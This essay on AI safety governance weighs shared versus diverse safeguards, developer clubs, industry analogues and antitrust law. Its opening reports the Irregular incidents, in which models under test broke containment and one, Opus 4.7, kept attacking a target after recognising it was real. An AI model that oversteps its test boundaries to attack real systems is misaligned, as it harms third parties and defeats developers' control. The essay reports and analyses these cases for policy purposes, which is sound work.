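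Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the Irregular cases were about managing a supplier rather than four developers losing control of four models. That is mostly right. The developers had switched off many of their usual safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do without them. They all relied on the same containment instead, so the hole in it affected all of them.

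The models' own behaviour was the last layer of protection, and it did vary. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the unreleased model stopped. Google says Gemini stopped too. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from a few uncontrolled cases, but this variety probably limited the damage.

The shared supplier also helped spread the warning. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, found the break-ins and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. With four separate suppliers, Anthropic's discovery might not have reached OpenAI for weeks, and OpenAI would have had less reason to think it had the same problem. The public waited longer, since Google confirmed its case only after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Google said it had no need to announce it because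 its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat.

Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer that checked 1,000 of its own runs would have had about a 10% chance of seeing one. A firm with access to all its customers' records has a much better chance if it searches them, but Irregular did not find the problem until Anthropic did.

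Private arrangements don't guarantee safety, since OpenAI's containment failed in the Hugging Face case even though Irregular was not involved. But four different arrangements with separate suppliers would probably not all have had the same flaw at the same time.

### One requirement, several techniques

The usual answer to the monoculture objection is to share the requirement and let each developer choose the technique. A shared rule could prohibit models under test from reaching the internet without written approval, and require someone to check this before each run by trying to contact an outside server. One developer might use a firewall, while another might physically disconnect its machines. A faulty firewall would then affect only the first developer.

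The US nuclear regulator asks for key safety functions to be "redundant and diverse", as *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) notes. The same paper describes what can happen when safety mechanisms depend on the same conditions. A nuclear bomb with four safety mechanisms fell from an aircraft that was breaking up. The break-up made two of them useless and the fall disengaged a third, so only the fourth prevented an explosion.

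Suppose a common requirement cuts each of the five developers' failure rates from 10% to 5%. The result then depends heavily on whether their techniques are really unrelated:

| Arrangement | At least one model open | All five open |
|---|---|---|
| Private safeguards, 10% each | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Common requirement, unrelated techniques, 5% each | 23% | About 1 in 3 million |
| The same, but a shared weakness causes 2 of the 5 points | 16% | 1 in 50 |

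In the last row, 2% of attacks exploit something that all five developers have in common, which makes a simultaneous failure more than 60,000 times as likely as in the row above. This removes almost all the benefit of using different techniques. Each developer still has a failure rate of 5%, so someone who tested the models one at a time would not notice the difference.

Developers share many such things. They may train their filters on the same public list of jailbreaks, distil from the same teacher or hire the same testing firm. If a common requirement comes with a compulsory test, they will all adjust their techniques to pass it, so a flaw in the test can become a flaw in every product. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a related danger in using AI models to write, defend and test software. If models with the same blind spots do all three jobs, the tester will miss the flaws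 the builder introduced. A developer that used one language model to write example attacks, train a filter on them and grade the results would have the same problem.

Requiring developers to name the filters, teacher models and testing firms they depend on could address some of this. An outside laboratory could also run the same attacks on every model and publish which attacks worked on several of them. The measure from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues would then show whether the models had become more alike, which separate scores for each model cannot show.

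Variety also affects which safeguard is worth adding. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the ones they already use. Suppose a developer's filter misses 10% of attacks. Adding a second filter that misses 20%, independently of the first, would let 2% through. Adding one that misses only 5%, all of them attacks that the first also misses, would let 5% through, so the filter that misses 20% is the better addition.

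Developers can also vary their safeguards without each building one from scratch. Microsoft announced in 2006 that it would add "code-scrambling diversity" to Windows Vista to make it more resistant to viruses and worms, as CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported. Users would get the same product, but an attack that worked on one copy would not automatically work on another. AI developers could similarly share a method for building a filter while each trains its own version on partly secret examples. The filters need not be less accurate as a result. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give different answers in individual cases.

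The objection also applies much less to some kinds of sharing than to others. If five developers share a warning about a new jailbreak, they still have five different filters, and each can respond in its own way. A shared test is riskier, because every developer may prepare for the same questions. A shared filter or secret key is the riskiest, because one successful attack can work against every company that uses it.

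A common safeguard can still be worth having if only some developers adopt it. Suppose four developers have independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, and a fifth, with less money and skill, has one that fails 30% of the time. The chance that at least one developer's safeguard fails is 54%. If the fifth developer installs a copy of one competitor's safeguard, that chance falls to 34%, while the chance that all five fail together rises from about 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 10,000. If all five used that safeguard, the chance of at least one failing would drop further, to 10%, but the chance of all five failing together would also be 10%.

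## Can a club of developers hold its members to a common standard?

A developer with weak safeguards can make everyone safer by installing a competitor's better ones, but it must be willing to do so. A club of developers might persuade it by offering members benefits that outsiders cannot get. Chemical companies, nuclear operators and stockbrokers have all tried to police themselves through such organisations, with very different results.

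### The best size for a club

The economist James Buchanan worked out the basic theory in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). The theory covers goods that a group can share but that become crowded, such as a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the others' fees but leaves them less room to swim. The members do best if they stop admitting people once the saving from another fee no longer makes up for the extra crowding.

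Suppose several AI developers equally share the cost of a testing laboratory, which is 100 a year. Each member also adds a burden equivalent to 1 a year for every member, including itself, through longer queues, slower decisions and a higher risk of leaks. With n members, each bears 100/n + n, which is 29 with four members, 20 with ten and 25 with twenty. Ten members would therefore turn an eleventh away. The public may badly need that developer to join, particularly if its safeguards are the weakest, so the group size that is best for its members can be too small for everyone else.

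### When joining pays

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed a club of countries to discourage free riding. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world. Club members would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations of 15 regions, no ambitious club lasted without a tariff. At moderate carbon prices, tariffs of a few per cent persuaded most regions to join, while higher carbon prices required higher tariffs. Outsiders still benefited from the members' cuts, but they lost trade because of the tariff.

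The same reasoning gives a condition for joining a safety club. Suppose a developer spends 10 to meet a standard and gets 4 back, perhaps because it faces fewer lawsuits. Complying leaves it 6 worse off, so it will join only if the benefits reserved for members are worth more than 6. In general, if compliance costs c and returns b, the reserved benefits R must satisfy R > c − b.

R includes only the benefits that non-members don't get. If the members' good conduct makes people trust the whole industry, non-members benefit from that trust too. A club might also persuade the government not to pass a stricter law, but this would spare non-members as well, so it gives a developer little reason to join.

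The cost of complying can fall as the club grows, because a careful developer loses fewer customers to careless rivals. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said that pausing work on its most capable models in September 2026 came at a competitive cost. In November it called for common standards so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. Suppose that 3 of the 10 in the example is sales lost to rivals that do not comply. Once all the rivals have joined and comply, the cost falls to 7 and a reward worth more than 3 is enough, so the first members need a larger reward than the last.

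A company can also join and then not comply. It would collect the members' benefits and save the net cost of 6. If the club catches it with probability q and expels it, its expected loss is qR, so compliance pays only when qR > 6:

| Chance that the club catches a member that does not comply | Members' benefits must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 25% | 24 |
| 10% | 60 |

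Without inspections, no reward is large enough to make members comply, since they keep it even if they cheat. Fines can make up for modest rewards. If membership is worth 8 and inspectors catch half of those who cheat, a cheat loses only 4 on average through expulsion, but adding a fine of more than 4 makes compliance the better choice.

### Rewards that leave outsiders no weaker

The most obvious reward a safety club could offer is exclusive access to its members' best filters and collections of attacks. But unlike Nordhaus's tariffs, withholding these tools from non-members would leave the weakest model as easy to misuse as before.

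Withholding defences also puts the least pressure on the developer that most needs it. Suppose a careful developer values the club's defences at 8 and a careless one values them at 1, and both face a net cost of 6. The careful one joins and the careless one stays out. A better reward is something that a careless company wants just as much:

| Reward | Why a careless developer might want it | Where it has little effect |
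|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | They bring in money | Developers that sell mainly to consumers or give their models away |
| Better insurance terms | They lower its costs | Harms for which nobody can sue, and disasters too large to insure |
| Access to computing power | Frontier models need huge numbers of chips | Developers that own their data centres |
| Reputation | Business customers may prefer a certified product | Customers who want a model that refuses less |

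Government contracts are probably the easiest place to start, because one large buyer can set the terms without waiting for the industry to agree. An insurer loses money if it trusts a careless company, so it has its own reason to inspect. Restricting access to computing power could put more pressure on a developer than any of the others, but it is also easier to abuse. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and also develop AI models, so they could use a safety rule to cut off a competitor.

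Developers can face reputational pressure without belonging to a club. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assesses developers whether or not they have agreed to a common standard. It found that their safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. Customers can use such an index to avoid a careless company.

Whatever reward a club offers also limits how strict it can be. Suppose membership is worth 8 to each of four developers, and a strict standard has net costs of 3, 5, 7 and 12 for them. Three will join. A mild standard with half those costs would attract all four. Now let each developer pose a risk of 10 without a standard, 5 under the mild one and 2 under the strict one, and assume that members comply:

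| Standard | Members | Total risk | Risk from the worst developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Mild | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| Strict | 3 | 16 | 10 |

The strict standard is better against accidents, which add up across companies, but the mild one is better if attackers can pick the weakest model. The club could keep all four members under the strict standard only if it raised the reward above 12.

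### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company decided against a general release and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The project's partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

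Glasswing easily passes the test for joining, because members received something valuable without having to change how they protected any AI models of their own. But this also means the project did not hold them to a common safeguard standard. Although Google and Microsoft both develop AI, they took part as makers of widely used software.

The project avoided much of the harm that comes from withholding a defence. The model could have helped attackers as well as defenders, so restricting access protected outsiders too. When a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in Linux or a web browser, everybody who installs the update benefits, whether or not they had access to the model. The project left out organisations whose software no partner was examining, such as a hospital with its own booking system.

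Anthropic could have demanded more from the partners that also develop AI, such as a minimum standard for resisting jailbreaks. The reward might well have been large enough to persuade them. But if a partner had refused, flaws in its software could have gone unrepaired for longer, and its users would have suffered.

### What the chemical industry promised

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of chemical companies unconnected to the plant. In 1988, the industry's main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to take part, promising to follow codes of practice covering areas such as pollution and plant safety. For most of the next decade, members largely reported on their own progress, without compulsory outside inspection, and the association did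 not expel companies for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tracked the emissions of about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using figures that companies had to report to the government. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were also more likely to join, so membership was not a reliable sign of good performance.

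Companies choose whether to join, which makes such comparisons difficult. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in two studies published in 2013. In one, they estimated that Responsible Care raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by about 16% relative to comparable plants. In the other, they estimated that it cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about two thirds.

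One plausible explanation for this split is that accidents cost companies more than pollution does. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its own workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours. The programme may have helped companies take measures that already nearly paid for themselves. Similarly, an AI club without inspections might improve how developers contain their own agents but do little about customers who use a model to harm strangers.

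### Why nuclear operators listened to each other

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every operator of a US commercial nuclear plant belongs to it. Teams that include engineers from other operators inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades, but it has presented them to the operators' chief executives at their meetings, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know its grade. The operators' mutual insurance company also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

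Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because operators believed that another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. The law gave them a more direct stake in each other's conduct, since the owners of all the other plants may have to contribute to a compensation fund after a major accident at one. In terms of the joining condition, each operator already bore a good part of the harm from failing to inspect a plant competently.

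Even so, INPO's criticism was not always enough. It warned for years about poor management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then complained bluntly to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator showed that it would close a plant.

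American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but nobody can say how much. The government tightened its rules during the same period, and every operator belonged to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with.

INPO also had an advantage that AI developers lack. In its early years, most American electricity companies were regional monopolies, so an operator could show its plant to another company's engineers without worrying that that company would take its customers. An engineer from OpenAI who inspected Google's safeguards would learn things that OpenAI could use to compete with Google.

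### A licence to sell shares

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation funded by its members, more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, but the law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join. FINRA inspects members, fines them and can expel them from the business. A government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals. The benefit reserved for members is therefore permission to trade, which is worth more to almost any broker than the cost of complying.

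FINRA's effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the same brokers would have done without it, but its public records show how much misconduct remains. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records to follow all registered financial advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people. They found that about 7% had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of these found work in the industry within a year, so even a club with every formal power can leave many offenders in business.

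INPO and FINRA both send in inspectors who do not work for the company being inspected, can penalise poor conduct, and have a state regulator that can step in when they fail. Responsible Care had none of these features in its first decade. Three industries are too few to prove which feature mattered most, but the calculation for a cheating member suggests that inspection and penalties are hard to use separately, since a penalty does little to deter cheating if nobody detects it.

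### The AI industry's existing clubs

The AI industry has one established club and a looser agreement, and three companies plan another organisation:

| Arrangement | Who inspects members? | What can a member lose? | Can a regulator step in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody | Possibly access to shared warnings | No regulator oversees it |
| White House Accord | An auditor that the member hires | Nothing specified | No formal enforcement |
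| Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided | Undecided | Not under the reported plan |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members fund it, and it publishes guidance, supports research and runs the agreement under which they warn each other about attacks. Companies should find it easy to join, because membership costs them little and gives them useful information. But the Forum does not inspect its members' safeguards or punish members that ignore its advice. Google's poor result in FAR.AI's test suggests that membership is no more reliable a sign of safety in AI than it was in the chemical industry.

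Pledges made outside the Forum also have a mixed record. METR counted sixteen companies that agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more that joined later. By March 2025, the month after the deadline set in Seoul, twelve of the twenty had published one. The other eight had not, although publishing a document is one of the easiest things a standard could require.

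The White House Accord covers more difficult work. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a voluntary, one-page agreement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out its four layers. First, a company monitors its models, partly to make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. Finally, independent members of the company's board review the reports and make sure managers fix any problems.

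The layers include outside inspection, which Responsible Care lacked in its first decade. But the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and each company chooses and pays its auditor. If the auditor finds a serious fault, the company's board decides what to do about it. A signatory that ignores the auditor keeps the benefits of signing, which are mainly good publicity.

The signatories met government officials on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum "internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January. A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has settled what the auditor will check. If each company writes its own internal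 standards, a clean audit could mean something different at each of the six companies.

The dates are still useful because outsiders will be able to tell whether a company has met them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the Accord the legal force it lacks. As of early December, however, there was still "no real enforcement", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article.

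According to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026), 400 researchers from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had already argued in October that voluntary commitments were not enough. They proposed a body that would set containment standards for the entire industry and publish a record of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign because he considered the recent incidents mainly engineering mistakes, not evidence of a threat to humanity's existence. Even if he is right, INPO's inspectors look for engineering mistakes, so his objection is a stronger argument against the signatories' fears than against their proposal.

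### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA and called for "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" testing of frontier models (discussed in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing the industry down, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two.

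The companies first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives more detail from The Information's reporting, which relied on unnamed sources. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA had publicly opposed new controls, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. So the companies kept FINRA as their model but dropped, at least for now, the idea of a government regulator like the one that oversees FINRA.

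The proposed Authority would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and spell out how developers should carry out promises they have already made. It would also certify auditors. That could help the White House Accord, because a common certificate would make it harder for a company to hire an auditor who knows little about AI or asks few questions.

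As of September, the working group had also not decided whether the Authority would run tests itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs some tests, but some people in the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The group was considering well-known people for the leading posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

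The membership rules were also undecided. Meta and many developers of open-weight models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the Authority could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority itself would set the benchmarks for which models needed assessment. Stan adds that the Authority's enforcement powers had not been set out.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported hopes of launching the Authority at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. The Authority does not appear to have opened by early December. A news aggregator has claimed that it launched in October, but none of the three companies is known to have confirmed this. When Anthropic and OpenAI again called for common rules on 30 November, press accounts described proposals for new standards and laws but did not mention an Authority already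 in operation.

If the Authority does open in the reported form, its effect will depend heavily on what a certificate is worth to developers. Suppose compliance has a net cost of 6 for every developer, and good publicity is worth 2. Companies that already meet the standard might still join, because they have already paid most of that cost. A weak developer would stay out, because joining would leave it 4 worse off. If a government department bought models only from certified developers, and those contracts were worth another 5, the weak developer would gain 1 by joining. The Authority could then influence companies with no particular interest in safety, provided its inspectors also had a good chance of catching those that cheated.

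Apart from Google, the Authority's founders are not the developers it most needs to reach. xAI did worst in FAR.AI's test, and of the three arrangements, only the Accord is known to include it. Google would have to hold itself to a standard that one of its recent models might have failed.

### Does the club protect its founders?

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he objected to who would write the rules and whose interests they would protect, but did not dispute that AI needs guardrails.

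Others have made similar complaints about the laws the large developers support. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", Ya Libnan reports. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies that make many small custom models cannot. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety fears to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts.

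Fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. An assessment that costs $20 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales and 20% at one with $100 million. A club can reduce the burden on small members by charging larger ones more, as FINRA does, but a small company must still pay its own engineers to prepare for the assessment.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, is a good example of what Gomez fears. It both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1994, William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the shares they almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. In 1996,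 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that the association had failed to police the dealers properly, and made it reform. An AI club under the present plan would have no equivalent of the Commission to correct it.

The founders have a reasonable reply. Hassabis wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of the money because large-scale testing needs scarce specialists and a great deal of computing power. A standard for frontier models would also spare most small companies, since their models would fall below the threshold. The binding rules the founders request would constrain them too. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes Amodei's proposals, which include giving outside assessors the same access as an employee and allowing a regulator to block a dangerous release. A company that only wanted to hurt its competitors would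 be unlikely to choose rules that could stop its own next product.

This reply answers the charge of bad faith better than the charge of self-interest. A rule can burden the developers who write it and still burden their rivals more. For example, a founder might sincerely believe that account monitoring is essential and write it into the standard. Open-weight developers could not then comply for copies running on other people's computers, however carefully they had filtered the training data. Some people who spoke to The Information worried that the Authority would become a barrier to entry, especially for open-weight developers.

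A standard could instead specify the result. It might require that a skilled team with $100,000 and the same access as customers cannot get useful help with a biological weapon. The team would attack a closed model through its ordinary interface, but could alter the weights of an open one. An open-weight developer could pass by making sure its model never learned the dangerous material. If it failed, it would be because the team had demonstrated a danger, not because the founders preferred closed models. Small developers cannot expect a complete exemption, because a small model that is easy to alter could still cause serious harm.

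Gomez's company, Cohere, has since accepted common standards in another setting. In November 2026, Cohere, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic were among ten companies that joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and follow common technical standards. It was unclear how anyone would enforce these promises, and Google and Meta had not signed. But Cohere's signature fits Gomez's claim that he objected to who controlled the rules.

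The founders of the planned Authority could answer part of that objection before the Authority opens. They could give smaller and open-weight developers seats on the body that writes the tests, publish the threshold at which a model needs assessment, and let any developer take the test. The threshold matters most because, if the three founders can move it at will, they can set it just below a rival's next model, and under the reported plan the rival would have no regulator to appeal to.

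## What must the law permit, and what must it require?

The members of a club of AI developers compete with each other, so some of their agreements may be illegal. A developer that stays outside the club can ignore its rules unless a law makes it comply.

### Four kinds of agreement between rivals

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. Greater public safety does not easily count as a benefit under that test. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the defence, reasoning that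 anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful has to persuade Congress.

The legal risk for AI developers depends heavily on what they agree to do:

| Agreement | Legal risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Share attacks and warnings | Low | Exchanging prices or release plans as well |
| Use a common test | Usually low | Writing the test to keep a rival out |
| Refuse to deal with firms that fail it | High if the group controls something those firms need | Giving them no way to appeal |
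| Delay releases together | Highest | Including most of the market |

Companies can use a common test to improve safety or to shut out a competitor. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association to vote down a proposal that would have allowed plastic conduit in buildings. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that they could be liable under antitrust law. Developers of closed models would take a similar risk if they outvoted open-weight developers on a rule that only closed models could meet.

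A joint refusal to deal carries more legal risk because it can put a company out of business. In a 1961 case, a gas industry association denied its seal of approval to a new burner, and gas companies then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. The Supreme Court let the manufacturer's lawsuit go ahead. If cloud companies jointly refused computing power to developers without a safety certificate, they could expect a similar lawsuit. A customer that decides on its own to buy only certified models faces much less risk.

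A joint delay restricts output, as a cartel does, so regulators have reason to be suspicious even when the companies talk about public health. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of slowing the adoption of pollution-control devices by promising that none would install them before the others, using a patent-sharing agreement as cover. The carmakers settled without admitting the accusation.

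### Does safety need an exemption?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. Critics took this as a request for an antitrust exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026) called "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

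Current and former officials were sceptical too, according to an analysis on Mondaq. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Commission, said laws on dangerous products already apply to AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, argued that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

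Woodward pointed to a 2014 statement in which his department and the Commission told companies that sharing technical information about cyber threats, such as the signature of an attack or a way to block it, was unlikely to break antitrust law. In 2015 Congress added an explicit but temporary exemption for such sharing. The statement is easy to apply to information about jailbreaks. It does not settle whether companies may discuss when to release a model or how much to spend on training it, because companies are supposed to compete on those decisions.

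Even lawful sharing can seem too risky to a cautious developer. Suppose a developer would gain 2 from sharing its attack data, but its lawyers see a 1% chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost 300. The expected cost is 3, so the developer doesn't share. If official guidance cut the chance to 0.2%, the expected cost would fall to 0.6 and the developer would share. The same guidance would hardly help with a joint delay, where the chance of losing might be 50%.

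Congress can also reduce the cost of losing a lawsuit. A successful plaintiff normally receives three times its losses, but research joint ventures and standards bodies that notify the authorities in advance pay only the actual losses. In the example, this would cut the cost from 300 to 100 and the expected cost to 1, which is low enough for the developer to share. The protection covers a standards body but not the companies that take part in it. To qualify, the body must have an open and balanced process with a right of appeal, so the planned Standards Authority would have a legal reason to give smaller developers a say.

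For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether companies need an exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Most said no but wanted guidance, perhaps through Justice Department letters telling a company whether the department would challenge a specific plan. One respondent thought even the ordinary rule of reason was being applied too broadly, because the 1978 engineers' case arguably prevents courts from accepting greater safety as a justification for lost competition. That seems right for a naked agreement to slow down, so better guidance cannot make such an agreement legally safe.

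Guidance also binds only the agency that issues it. State governments and private plaintiffs can still sue, although courts may find the guidance persuasive. A statute could protect companies from those lawsuits too, and Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a bill on the subject. Such a law would probably be safest if it listed what companies may exchange, as the 2015 exemption did. A general exemption for "safety" would protect both a warning about a jailbreak and the carmakers' alleged agreement.

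European Union law reaches much the same result. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition but excuses those that bring technical progress, share the benefits with consumers and restrict no more than necessary. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to the companies standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. By the same logic, AI developers may agree on a minimum safety score but may not agree to avoid exceeding it.

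A government that wants every developer to wait can avoid most of these problems by ordering the delay itself. Companies may lobby for such a rule together, and once it binds all of them they don't need an agreement.

### Making the outsider comply

A careless developer that would lose 6 by complying, and values a club's benefits at only 1, stays outside the club. A law can still make it comply by imposing a fine, if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds 6. Unlike the club's rewards, a fine works even on a company that doesn't value shared filters or a good reputation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei now argues for compulsory rules, as in aviation and medicine, because a single company that ignores them could endanger the public.

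The maximum fines in enacted laws vary widely. California's transparency law for frontier developers allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

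Suppose a developer has $10 billion in turnover and faces a duty that costs $20 million a year to meet. The EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, so complying saves money if the chance of that fine is above about 7%. Under the California law, even a guaranteed $1 million fine for one violation would cost less than complying. Fines for several violations can add up, and a company also risks bad publicity, so the smaller fines still have some deterrent effect. But a regulator that could stop a release would have much more power over a large developer than one that could only fine it $1 million.

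### Whose standard does the law enforce?

A law can hold every developer to the same standard or make each one follow the standard it wrote for itself. The second kind can penalize a developer for missing its own target even if it tests more than its competitors. Suppose developer A promises to run ten safety tests and runs nine, while developer B promises two and runs both. A may have broken the law and B has not, although B did far less testing. A then has a reason to promise less the next year.

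Most of the laws now on the books are of this second kind:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Does it fix a common test? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Applied since August 2025 | Not yet, although it calls for standardised protocols |
| California's transparency law | In force | No, each developer publishes and follows its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | No, much the same as California |
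| Illinois SB 315 and California's 2026 auditing laws | Enacted | Apparently not |

The EU comes closest to a common test. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, and to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice for these models, published in 2025. Signatories must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory still decides how much risk is acceptable and must justify that decision to the Commission. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act binds it anyway, whereas a voluntary club could not bind a company that refused to join.

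Auditing makes it harder for a developer to publish a framework and then ignore it. But an auditor who checks each company against its own framework would pass developer B and fail developer A. Audits allow developers to be compared only if the law also specifies what auditors measure, and neither Illinois nor California appears to have done so. The plan Australia announced in November 2026, after the Medicare breach, is still a proposal and sets no test that developers must pass.

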